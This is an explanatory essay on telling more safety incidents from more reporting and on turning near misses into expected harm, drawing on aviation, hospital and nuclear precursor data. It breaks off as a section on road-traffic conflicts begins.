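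The official count also depended on human judgment. An FAA system automatically flagged 874 risky encounters in radar data from around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls over the same period. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but an encounter can be dangerous even when everyone follows the rules.

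A former tower employee told investigators that aircraft often came closer together than the rules allowed, that most of these cases went unreported, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". The Army's near-miss system had no reports from the area, and pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. The lack of Army reports was not evidence that its helicopters kept a safe distance.

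### Who had seen the data

Nobody had routinely counted the encounters before the collision, although radar had recorded them, and the total of 15,214 apparently did not exist until afterwards. Analysts in the FAA's data-sharing programme gave it to investigators in the days and weeks after the collision. The programme had already noticed some risk from helicopters near two bridges further from the airport, but the collision-avoidance data it used couldn't show encounters closer in.

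PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its own pilots' reports and cockpit data but could not see the FAA's radar analyses. Neither the airline, the pilots' union nor the controllers' union identified an unusual risk of collision with helicopters. The Army did not take part in the FAA's programme, request its data, or routinely use the data the FAA published. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had triggered alarms on airliners, and one changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

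The FAA had access to most of the records, and its officials admitted at a hearing that they had missed the signs. The NTSB concluded that several sources had shown a collision risk beforehand, but that limited access to and use of the data had kept people from recognising and reducing the risk. It gave the probable cause as the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, its failure to review such routes regularly or act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to teach its pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

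### Finding a hazard and measuring it

The 33 ASRS reports are too few to estimate how often aircraft came close to each other, but they describe much of what the investigators later found. NTSB staff read the 13 filed since 2010. Pilots complained that controllers had not told them about helicopters, and controllers described the strain of handling helicopters and airliners at once, as the controller was doing on the night of the collision. Some reports mentioned helicopters flying too high, and others described close calls on the approach to runway 33, which the jet was using when it crashed. In April 2024, a pilot who had just flown over a helicopter he never saw asked for better separation between the two kinds of traffic.

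Some people had already recognised the danger from a single event. After a regional jet and a military helicopter nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or eliminating the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport. The FAA did neither. It also refused to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to ground movements.

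The group could identify the hazard from the layout of the route, without knowing how many near misses there had been. A helicopter flying at the permitted 200 feet along the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to runway 33, and less if it strayed towards the middle of the river. One report is enough to establish this if it leads somebody to check the chart.

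The important reports are easier to pick out in hindsight, however. After the collision, the NTSB knew to search for close calls between helicopters and airliners at one airport. Before it, these made up 85 of 16,116 voluntary pilot reports related to the airport, or about 0.5%, and about 0.05% of 172,518 mandatory reports from controllers. Ranking the airport's problems by number of reports would have put helicopters close to the bottom. PSA was paying attention to the airport, but the reason was mistakes on the ground.

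To decide which known hazards to fix first, an analyst has to measure how often each one occurs. Radar can provide this measurement if the analyst defines the event in advance and counts every flight. For example, between January 2024 and January 2025, 523 helicopter flights used the stretch of the route where the collision happened, and 260 of them, almost half, exceeded the altitude limit at least once. That figure doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. It shows that the altitude limit was a poor safeguard, and the FAA could have calculated the figure at any time.

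The NTSB has asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and to publish a database of all of them. People could then compare airports or years, if they also account for how many aircraft were flying. Written reports would still be needed, because a radar track can show that a helicopter was 300 feet below an airliner but not that the controller forgot to mention it.

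## How can more events be told from more reporting?

More events and more complete reporting both raise the number of reports. The two are easiest to tell apart when reporting rules change so suddenly that the danger can't have changed as fast, as happened in Denmark in 2001.

### Denmark's change of law

Danish pilots who reported a mistake used to risk prosecution, and newspapers could request their reports. In 1997, the country's civil aviation authority had to reveal the contents of some reports under the freedom of information act. Aircraft operators complained, and the next year the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the authority's directors (Christensen, 2007).

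A law that came into force in August 2001 made reporting compulsory and banned the authority from disclosing the reports. It also protected people from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, except for accidents, sabotage and negligence caused by substance abuse.

Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government initiative. Most of this increase obviously came from more reporting rather than more danger. The 980 reports included 40 to 50 losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, compared with 15 the year before. If the true number of these was about the same in both years, controllers had previously reported well under half of them. They had apparently reported almost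 nothing less serious.

Denmark also gave controllers a new legal duty to report, an electronic form, and briefings from a new team of investigators, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from the protection. The fall after 1997 is more informative about confidentiality, because it followed the disclosures and no new duty or form. Reporting also fell in the Netherlands after prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 incident at Schiphol airport, where a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The court did not punish them, but Moxon reported for FlightGlobal that the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol blamed the case for a 50% fall in reporting. Dekker and Laursen write more generally that reports jump when a system becomes confidential and sometimes stop when a court threatens to expose the people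 who file them.

Pilots' reports rose less than controllers'. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) puts the increase at more than 75%. If pilots' reports had halved by 1998 and stayed at that level until the law changed, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only 88% of the 1996 level. Some of the increase may therefore have been a recovery from the drop that followed the disclosures.

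Later reports are harder to interpret. They revealed many cases in which an aircraft might have strayed onto a runway, and in autumn 2002 the authority ran a campaign against these runway incursions. Christensen gives the yearly numbers for private flying from 2002 to 2006 as 23, 52, 31, 18 and 9, and sees a gradual improvement. The number probably doubled in 2003 because the campaign taught pilots to recognise and report incursions. If so, the later fall could be partly due to pilots forgetting the campaign. The authority had traced most of the problem to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, so somebody could have settled the question by watching its runways on a few randomly chosen days each year.

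### How much do hospital staff report?

Hospitals allow a similar check, because patients' records describe many injuries that staff never report. Reviewers read a sample of patients' records and list the adverse events (harm caused by medical care). They then check which of these events are in the hospital's reporting system.

Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, did this for 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, did the same for 960 patients in Sweden. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* covers the Netherlands.

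The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice checked how much patient harm hospitals capture, using patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) covers patients discharged in October 2008. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) covers those discharged in October 2018.

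| Study | What counted as captured | Share of harmful events captured |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch study | A report by staff | 2% |
| Sari and colleagues | A report by staff | 5% |
| Rutberg and colleagues | A voluntary report | 6.3% |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | A report by staff | 14% |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | An entry in any of the hospital's reporting or surveillance systems | 35%, with another 16% unclear |

The last two rows are not directly comparable. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured in the later study, reviews of medical records flagged 54% and real-time monitoring flagged 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals may therefore know about more of the harm they do even if their staff are no more willing to report it.

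The rate of harm hardly changed in those ten years. HHS OIG found that 27% of Medicare inpatients suffered harm in October 2008 and about a quarter in October 2018. If each of those patients had one harmful event, the number of events that hospitals captured rose from about 38 per 1,000 patients to at least 88. An administrator who saw only the hospitals' counts could have concluded that care had become more than twice as dangerous.

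Fear of punishment doesn't explain most of the missing reports in these American studies. In the first, hospital administrators classified 62% of all events as ones that staff did not think they had to report. In the second, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. A law like Denmark's would not persuade nurses to report what they consider a normal complication of surgery.

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a report either. Federal or state rules required hospitals to notify an outside body of 15 of the 94 captured events, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had done so for five of them.

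### Are hospitals that report more safer?

If staff report only a small share of harmful events, a hospital with few reports may simply have staff who rarely report. For this reason, regulators often take a high reporting rate as a good sign. England's Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, treats readiness to report incidents and learn from them as a key safety indicator, according to *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?*. General practices in England reported an average of about one incident each in the year to September 2017, which is probably fewer than occurred.

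But a high rate can also mean that a hospital has many incidents. Suppose one hospital has 200 incidents per 1,000 admissions and its staff report 30% of them, while another has 600 and its staff report 10%. Both will file 60 reports per 1,000 admissions, which is close to the median for English hospitals in 2011. A regulator who treats reporting as a sign of openness will rate them equally, although patients in the second hospital face three times as many incidents.

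Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, tested whether a hospital's reporting rate is a guide to its safety. They had 5.9 million reports from 148 English hospital trusts, and compared each trust's reporting rate for 2011 with its other records. The correlation between reporting rates and death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, was −0.01. Patient satisfaction had no significant link with reporting either. An earlier analysis of the same reporting system had also found no link between high reporting and poor outcomes, but hospitals reported much less at that time.

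A correlation near zero could still hide a real connection. Openness would raise the number of reports in well-run hospitals and frequent mishaps would raise it in badly run ones, and the two effects could cancel out. Death rates are also a crude measure of safety, since research cited by Howell and colleagues shows that they are only weakly related to the share of deaths that better care would have prevented. Even so, the result supports Howell and colleagues' advice not to rank hospitals by reporting rate, whether high rates are counted as good or bad.

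They also conclude that hospitals with more reports had fewer legal claims against them. Their tables don't support this. The correlation between claims per bed and reporting rate is −0.15, which is not statistically significant, and the link is weaker once they allow for other factors.

Hospitals had higher reporting rates where more respondents to the staff survey said they had reported an incident in the last month, but not significantly higher rates where more said they had seen one. Rates were also higher where staff thought the hospital encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and lower where they thought it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that differences in reporting rates more closely reflect staff's willingness to report than the number of incidents they see.

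Howell and colleagues found a further sign of this in hospital pharmacies, where the odds that a report described a harmless incident were about three times as high. Pharmacists routinely check patients' medicines against what they should be taking, so they find errors before the patient takes the wrong medicine. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that pharmacies may actually have more near misses. But a department that starts checking every prescription will report more errors on the first day, before the checks have changed how anyone prescribes.

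### Separating events from reports

The surest way to tell more events from more reporting is to also count events by a method that doesn't depend on the same people's willingness to report them. Radar did this for aircraft near Reagan National Airport, and record reviews do it for hospitals. If both counts rise, there probably were more events, but if only the reports rise, staff have probably become more willing to file them.

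A hospital has too many records for experts to read them all, but they can read a random sample. Every month from 2009 to 2012, Rutberg and colleagues drew 20 records at random from a Swedish university hospital. They found 271 adverse events and searched the voluntary reporting system for each one. Staff had reported 17 of them, or 6.3%. With a sample this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 10%, but even at 10%, staff did not report most of the adverse events.

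Random selection keeps the sample representative, and a constant method allows comparison between years. The Swedish reviewers read the same number of records each month, with the same team and a 20-minute limit on the first reading, so a rise in what they found could not have come from reading more records or hiring more diligent reviewers. They found no significant change over four years, although the hospital had introduced rapid response teams, hand-hygiene checks and other safety measures.

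The reviewers' sample was too small to show that those measures had failed. They read 240 records a year, so each year's estimate of the share of patients harmed, about 20%, had a margin of error of around five percentage points either way. The hospital could have cut harm by a quarter and the reviewers might not have been able to detect it. To halve the margin, they would have had to read four times as many records.

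Staff filed 24,834 reports over the same four years. Extrapolating from the 17 matched events to all 128,100 admissions suggests that only about 2,300 of these reports concerned adverse events of the kind the reviewers looked for. Most of the others presumably described risks and near misses, such as faulty beds and mislabelled samples. If staff had filed 20% more of those, the total would have changed much more than it could have from any plausible change in harm.

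Comparing the severity of reports is an easier test because it needs no new data. Suppose a hospital's reports double from 1,000 to 2,000 in a year. If severe incidents also double, from 50 to 100, the hospital may well have become more dangerous. If they stay at 50, staff have more likely started reporting trivial incidents they used to ignore. Denmark's figures fit the second pattern, since losses of separation rose threefold while all reports rose 65-fold.

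This test assumes that staff report a fairly constant share of severe events and grade them consistently, but neither is certain. The second American study found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm. At a Scottish teaching hospital, staff gave 81 surgical incidents the most serious grade, and *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* found that 19 did not meet the criteria. In the English data, the odds that a report concerned a death were three times as high when a doctor filed it, so a campaign to get doctors to report could make incidents look more severe. The mix would also change if a hospital really had more minor incidents and the same number of severe ones.

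Another option is to use outcomes that are hard to hide, such as deaths, which Mendeloff and Burns compared with injury rates across American states. Hospital admissions can also work, because they leave a record outside the institution where the injury happened. A 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital. A nursing home could have lowered its count of reported falls by reporting fewer of them, but that would not have lowered its residents' hospital admissions. Such outcomes are rare, however, so a single nursing home would have to wait years to see a trend.

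### Estimating how many events nobody found

Researchers can also combine two incomplete lists of events to estimate how many events both lists missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

Suppose that a hospital's staff report 200 adverse events in a year, a review of the same patients' records finds 150, and 30 events appear on both lists. Staff had therefore reported 30 of the reviewers' 150 events, or 20%. If those 150 are typical of all the adverse events in the hospital, staff reported about 20% of the total. Since they reported 200, the total must be about 1,000:

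estimated total = events on first list × events on second list ÷ events on both = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different events (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither list. The estimated total depends heavily on the overlap of 30, which is subject to chance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 700 to 1,300.

A bigger problem than chance is that the calculation works only if events that staff reported are no more likely than others to turn up in the review. This is usually false, since a fall that breaks a patient's hip will probably appear on both lists, while a slightly late dose of antibiotics may appear on neither. The next table shows a hospital whose 3,100 adverse events would produce exactly the same two lists.

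| Type of event | True number | Staff report | Review finds | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Inconspicuous | 3,000 | 150 | 100 | 5 |
| All | 3,100 | 200 | 150 | 30 |

Here, staff and reviewers each catch half of the conspicuous events, but staff catch only one in 20 of the inconspicuous ones and reviewers one in 30. The formula still gives 1,000 events, less than a third of the true total. That estimate implies staff reported 20% of the events, when they reported about 6%. If both methods are more likely to catch the same events, they overlap more than the formula assumes, and the estimate is too low.

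Applying the formula to each type separately fixes this, giving 50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100 and 150 × 100 ÷ 5 = 3,000. But the hospital would have to know which features make an event conspicuous, and the second figure could easily be wrong by half because the overlap is only five.

The estimate is too high when the two methods detect different things. In the Dutch study, 441 patients had an adverse event in their records, 348 were involved in an incident report, complaint or claim, and only 16 were in both groups. The formula would give nearly 9,600 patients. This is almost certainly far too many, because people complain and file reports about many situations that do not count as adverse events, such as near misses. Those cases could not appear on the reviewers' list, so the overlap is too small. A clerk who fails to match a vaguely worded report to the right patient causes the same error. If ten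 of the 30 matches in the first example were missed, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500.

*Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, a French study of kidney injuries caused by drugs, avoids some of these problems by looking for one well-defined injury. It estimates that a specially assembled group of patients captured 75% of the cases, while the national voluntary reporting system captured 6.1%. Both sources could still miss a case that was hard for doctors to recognise.

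Record reviewers also overlook events. In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, two teams read the same 350 orthopaedic records using different methods, then had to re-examine the events that only one team had found. Reviewers can also find only what somebody wrote down. The nurse who picked up the wrong bag of fluid and put it back would leave no trace in the patient's notes. To estimate how often that happens, a hospital would need another way to detect it, such as an observer on the ward or a scanner that logs every bag.

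### When the count becomes a target

These tests become more important when managers reward or punish people according to the count. Suppose a company pays each crew a bonus for every three months without a recorded injury. A worker who sprains a wrist in the last week can cost the whole crew its bonus by reporting it, so he will probably strap it up and say nothing. A worker who breaks a leg can't hide it. Recorded sprains will therefore fall while recorded fractures stay the same, and the company may believe the bonus has made its sites safer.

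This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements of what bonuses do, but it fits what happens when reporting has other drawbacks for people. Danish reports halved when the authority could no longer keep them confidential, and English hospitals with a reputation for punishing staff had lower reporting rates. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* also identifies punishment and workload as major deterrents. The argument also fits the construction studies in which pushing injuries towards zero was associated with more deaths.

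A bonus for low injury counts may also lead people to prevent sprains, so a fall in minor injuries alone doesn't prove that anyone hid them. The company could compare its injury log with visits to the first-aid room, or ask a random sample of workers in confidence whether they had been hurt. If logged injuries fall and the other figures don't, the bonus has discouraged workers from reporting injuries.

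Quotas for near-miss reports cause the opposite problem. If each of 50 workers has to file two reports a month, the site will produce about 100 whether it had 40 near misses or 400. With 40, workers will fill the quota by reporting things like loose handrails and untidy cupboards, while with 400 they may stop at two reports each. The count then measures compliance with the quota. The Global Aviation Information Network suggests publishing how much each part of an organisation reports, to show staff that their colleagues trust the system, but warns against letting this turn into monthly quotas. It offers no data on the effects of quotas.

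If a regulator treats a high reporting rate as a sign of safety, it may unintentionally create a reporting quota. A hospital that wants to impress the regulator can ask staff to report trivial problems, such as missing pens, which is much easier than getting surgeons to report their own mistakes. The regulator could make this harder by looking for adverse events in a random sample of records and checking what share of them the hospital had reported.

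Organisations can encourage reporting without setting targets for the number of reports. Denmark's air traffic control service told controllers when it received their reports and when it finished analysing them, and discussed cases with them in groups twice a year. English hospitals where staff said they heard about changes made after incidents had higher reporting rates. American hospitals seem to do less of this. Of 48 captured harm events for which HHS OIG had enough information, hospitals investigated only 17, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. Better feedback should bring in more reports even if care is no more dangerous, so a hospital planning to introduce it would do well to start reviewing a fixed sample of records first.

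## How can a near miss be converted into expected harm?

Instead of applying one ratio to all near misses, an analyst can estimate two things for each event: its conditional probability of harm (q) and the size of that harm (h). The expected harm is the sum of the products:

expected harm = q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + q₃h₃ + …

The hard part is estimating q for an event that caused no harm. Nuclear engineers calculate it from a model of the power plant, Arnold Barnett estimated it from the outcomes of similar aviation events, and road safety researchers infer it from how close two vehicles came to colliding.

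### The nuclear precursor program

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored mishaps at American reactors since 1979. Its 1975 Reactor Safety Study had traced the combinations of failures that could cause core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt. A committee that reviewed the study recommended analysing real mishaps in the same way. According to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor program to do this shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

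The law requires nuclear plants to report any failure of a safety function. The NRC has inspectors based at every plant and can impose severe penalties, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". This removes most of the underreporting problem that hospitals and airlines have. Some failures still go unreported, because a plant doesn't usually have to file a report when only one of several duplicate systems fails.

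NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts turn a report into a probability. Suppose that a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The reactor shuts down automatically, but its fuel is still hot, and the plant needs its diesel generators to help keep it cool. The analyst takes the NRC's risk model of that plant, which contains the known paths from a power cut to core damage, and changes it to match the event:

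1. Whatever went wrong on the day gets a probability of 1. This includes the power cut and any equipment that was broken or in maintenance.
2. Equipment that worked, or that nobody needed, keeps its usual probability of failure.
3. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to core damage, allows for the chance that the crew would have fixed something in time, and adds up the paths.

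The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event like this one would lead to core damage. In a simplified example with invented numbers, all the generators fail in 1 out of 1,000 power cuts, a steam-driven pump then fails 1 time in 20, and the crew then fails to restore power in time 1 time in 10. A power cut therefore has a 1 in 200,000 chance of leading to core damage. If one generator had been out of service for maintenance, the chance of having no generator might have been 1 in 50. The probability of core damage would then have been 1 in 10,000, making the event 20 times as serious even though the power cut hurt nobody in either case.

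Often a near miss is only a fault found during a test, such as a broken generator. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If the fault raised the yearly probability by 4 in 100,000 and went unnoticed for three months, the increase over that period was 1 in 100,000.

The NRC classifies events by these probabilities.

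| NRC's term | Conditional probability, or increase in probability, of core damage |
|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 |

At some plants, the lowest threshold is raised for events that trigger a shutdown, to keep routine shutdowns out of the count. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut grid power to one of its two sets of safety equipment. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000,000, but doesn't count the fire as a precursor because Waterford's threshold for such events is 18 in 1,000,000.

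Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. The first screening eliminated 141 of them, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24. A tenth came from an inspection at Waterford, where a generator had failed a test but the plant had filed no event report. Six of the ten precursors involved emergency generators or the equipment around them. The NRC counted one broken generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania as two of those six, once for each of the plant's two reactors.

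None of the ten was important, let alone significant. The last significant precursor up to the end of 2024 was at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, with a probability of 6 in 1,000. The lid of the reactor vessel had corroded and could have started a leak. Debris could have clogged the system that recirculates leaked cooling water, and the pumps for injecting water at high pressure might also have failed. These faults were much more dangerous together than separately, because the recirculation system and the pumps were there to deal with leaks, but a log of faults would have listed them as three entries without showing the combined danger.

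### Why the weights matter more than the count

Suppose ten precursors in a year have a probability of 1 in 100,000 each and one has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The ten small ones add up to 1 in 10,000, so the large one accounts for about 91% of the total. If the plants had prevented five of the small ones, the number of precursors would have fallen from 11 to 6, but the summed probability by less than 5%.

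Risk is similarly concentrated in the real figures. The NRC found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both power cuts, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others.

Adding up probabilities also makes the result less sensitive to the definition of a precursor. In 1987, the program found 63 precursors, but it moved the 30 with probabilities below 1 in 1,000,000 out of the main report. This nearly halved the count but, by Sattison's figures, can't have reduced the summed probability by more than 3%. The radar counts near Reagan National Airport weren't weighted by probability, so they were more sensitive to which events qualified.

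The number of precursors can rise while the risk falls. The program found 169 precursors for 1969–1979, about 15 a year, and 58 for 1980–1981, or 29 a year, although Sattison describes the yearly numbers as about the same. Between the two periods, the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell about 14-fold, from 23 to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the lower risk partly to more reliable systems and additional protection after Three Mile Island.

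A stable count can also hide an improvement. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2004) reported no trend in the total number of precursors from 1993 to 2002. But precursors between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 had become significantly rarer, and those between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 more common. We would expect this pattern if mishaps had become milder.

Multiplying these probabilities by the damage an accident would do gives the expected harm. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that a core damage accident costs society roughly $100 billion on average. At that cost, a precursor that just qualifies as significant has an expected cost of $100 million, and one that barely qualifies as a precursor has an expected cost of $100,000. The average is very rough, since a few catastrophes account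 for much of it and many core damage accidents would cost far less. These amounts also don't show how much any one safeguard saved.

### Objections to adding up the probabilities

The NRC's first report used precursors to estimate how often core damage occurs. The simplest way to do this is to add up the conditional core damage probabilities (CCDPs) of all the observed precursors and divide by the time the reactors operated:

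estimated core damage frequency = (CCDP₁ + CCDP₂ + …) ÷ reactor-years

*The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) showed that this sum overestimates the true rate. An invented example shows how double counting can cause this. Suppose reactors run for a total of 1,000 reactor-years, and each loses grid power once every ten years on average and has no working generators 1% of the time. For simplicity, assume a power cut without generators always damages the core. We should expect about 100 power cuts, one of them while the generators are broken, and therefore one accident.

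An analyst who scores each of the 100 power cuts at 1% gets the correct total of 1 expected accident. But suppose the analyst also scores the broken generators that inspectors find. The reactors spend a total of 10 reactor-years without working generators, with a 1 in 10 chance of a power cut in each, which adds another expected accident. The estimate is now 2, twice the true figure, because the analyst has counted the same kind of accident under both power cuts and broken generators. The overcount can be larger if an accident requires more than two failures.

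The NRC avoids part of this problem. When a reactor shuts down while some of its equipment is broken, analysts may calculate one probability for the shutdown and another for the fault, but they use only the higher one. But if a generator breaks in March and the power fails in July, the sum still includes both events.

Scoring accidents that happened as certain can also cause overcounting. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1 because the core was damaged. Wheatley and colleagues object that the same circumstances would not always have led to an accident, because a valve that stuck open could have closed. Suppose that 100 events each have a 1% chance of ending in core damage and one of them does. Scoring the other 99 at 1% and the accident at 100% gives a total of 1.99, although the expected number of accidents was 1. The analyst should either count the accidents or add up the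 probabilities, but not combine the two. The 14-fold fall after 1979 may therefore be partly due to how the NRC scored one accident.

The sum also depends on the risk models and omits any accident path missing from them. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the non-negligible precursors at American plants between 2000 and 2010. In its early years, the program also set aside many events that it considered impractical to analyse. In 1990, it identified 28 precursors and set aside 53 potentially significant events.

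The NRC's models have also changed. The agency began including earthquakes in its analyses of all faulty equipment in 2018 and added high winds in 2020, so the same broken pump could score higher in 2021 than in 2016. Sattison listed many earlier changes like these and concluded that the program's reports should not be used to determine overall trends in risk.

In its 2024 report, the NRC nevertheless takes the lack of any significant increase in precursors as an indication that the plants' risk management and its own oversight are effective. This is weak evidence because two precursors account for most of the decade's risk. A count of two is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per decade, so the risk could have doubled without the statistical test detecting it.

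Statisticians have proposed other ways of combining the probabilities. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the simple sum with methods by Cooke and Goossens, by Bier and by Abramson, using precursors from 1990 to 1993. It can compare them only with each other, because nobody knows the true frequency. Learning it from experience would take a long time. If the frequency is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a country with 100 reactors should expect one core damage accident per century. Johnson and Rasmuson propose a Bayesian alternative that uses both equipment failures and the occasions when equipment worked.

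Wheatley and colleagues defend the approach for questions that need only an order-of-magnitude answer. They argue that most existing reactors have similar designs and face similar hazards, so analysts can pool precursors from different reactors and use approximate probabilities. They estimate around 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for American reactors since 1980, and take this as support for the frequencies that plants calculate from their risk models. But the American precursor probabilities also come from risk models, which accounts for some of the agreement.

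Overcounting by a factor of two or three matters much less when deciding which mishaps deserve attention, because the probability that a precursor will lead to an accident varies by factors of thousands. No plausible correction for double counting would make an ordinary broken generator as serious as the faults at Davis-Besse.

### Barnett's runway incursions

Risk models like the NRC's take a lot of work to build, and the model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 10,000 pages of documentation. In *Airlines as Baseball Players*, a presentation about measuring air safety, Barnett uses past outcomes instead. He borrowed the idea from the Oakland Athletics, a baseball team that had tried to separate its players' performance from their luck.

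Barnett measures harm in full-crash equivalents, the fraction of a flight's passengers who die. A crash that kills everyone on board scores 1, and one that kills a tenth of the passengers scores 0.1. He then gives each event the average score of similar past events, regardless of its own outcome. Suppose that 2% of the most serious runway incursions are collisions that kill half the passengers on one airliner. Every incursion in that category then scores 0.01. Barnett would consider a year with seven of them and no deaths lucky, because its expected harm is 0.07.

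The difficulty is deciding which events are similar. The FAA grades incursions by severity. From 1994 to 2007, there were 199 in category A, the most serious, 297 in category B and 1,152 in category C. Three incursions were fatal, and one of those killed all the passengers on a commercial plane. Barnett suggests assigning all the risk to category A, spreading it equally over all 1,648 incursions, or giving the most weight to A and the least to C.

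He describes such choices as judgment calls, "none of which are self-evidently correct", and the slides don't give his final weights. We can see how much the choice matters by applying different weights to two invented years. The first has 10 incursions in category A, 20 in B and 80 in C. The second has 5, 20 and 120. In the table, we assume that the 1994–2007 incursions caused one full-crash equivalent in total. In the last row, we also assume that an A counts ten times as much as a B, and a B ten times as much as a C.

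| How to share the risk | Score of one A | Score of one B | Score of one C | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A only | 0.0050 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Equally | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.067 | 0.088 |
| Most to A, least to C | 0.0042 | 0.0004 | 0.00004 | 0.053 | 0.034 |

Under equal weights, the risk rises by almost a third from the first year to the second, while under either of the other two weightings it falls by at least a third. Three fatal incursions are too few to show which weights are right, or even to estimate the average risk well, since a single crash that killed a planeload of passengers is compatible with an expected number of such crashes from about 0.03 to 5.6.

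The category an incursion receives partly reflects luck. If two pilots cross a runway by the same mistake, one pilot's incursion might be rated A because another plane was taking off, and the other's C because the nearest plane was still far away. The second pilot's mistake was just as capable of killing people, which is a reason to give category C some weight instead of putting it all on A. Equal weights would give C too much, because it will also include many incursions that could hardly have ended in a collision.

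The risk of a midair collision is harder still to estimate, because no scheduled American aircraft was in one between 1994 and 2008. The FAA recorded 65 critical near collisions involving such aircraft and another 372 that were potentially dangerous. The average past outcome is zero deaths, but Barnett doubts that anyone believes the risk was zero, and the 2025 collision near Reagan National showed that it is not. The data don't provide a better estimate. With no crashes in 65 critical near collisions, the 95% upper limit on the chance that one will end in a crash is about 4.5%. At that rate, about three collisions would be expected in the period.

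Barnett and three students applied the method to roughly 5,000 incidents and accidents. Their results show how much luck can distort the death risk in a single year.

| Year | Actual death risk per flight | Risk adjusted for luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 6.3 million |
| 1999 | 1 in 129 million | 1 in 5.8 million |
| 2003 | 1 in 9.3 million | 1 in 10.2 million |
| 2007 | 0 | 1 in 14.8 million |

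Judged by deaths alone, flying was about 20 times safer in 1999 than in 1995, then became much more dangerous again by 2003. The adjusted figures give a more believable history, in which 1999 was an ordinary year with very good luck and the risk fell by more than half between 1995 and 2007. The adjustment also uses non-fatal events better than Barnett's earlier comparisons of airlines, which gave a bird strike and a near collision the same weight if they fell in the same broad class.

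However, because the adjustment gives each event the average outcome of its category, it can show that incursions have become rarer but not that each one has become less likely to kill. If airlines fitted better seats and more passengers survived collisions, the score of an incursion would stay the same until enough collisions had happened to change the average.

### From close calls to crashes on the road

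A road junction may go a year without a serious crash, leaving no serious outcomes to average. But cameras can record thousands of encounters between vehicles there and measure how close each came to a collision. One common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither braked nor swerved, so a value of zero means contact. Researchers use the term "conflict" for an encounter with a very low time to collision.

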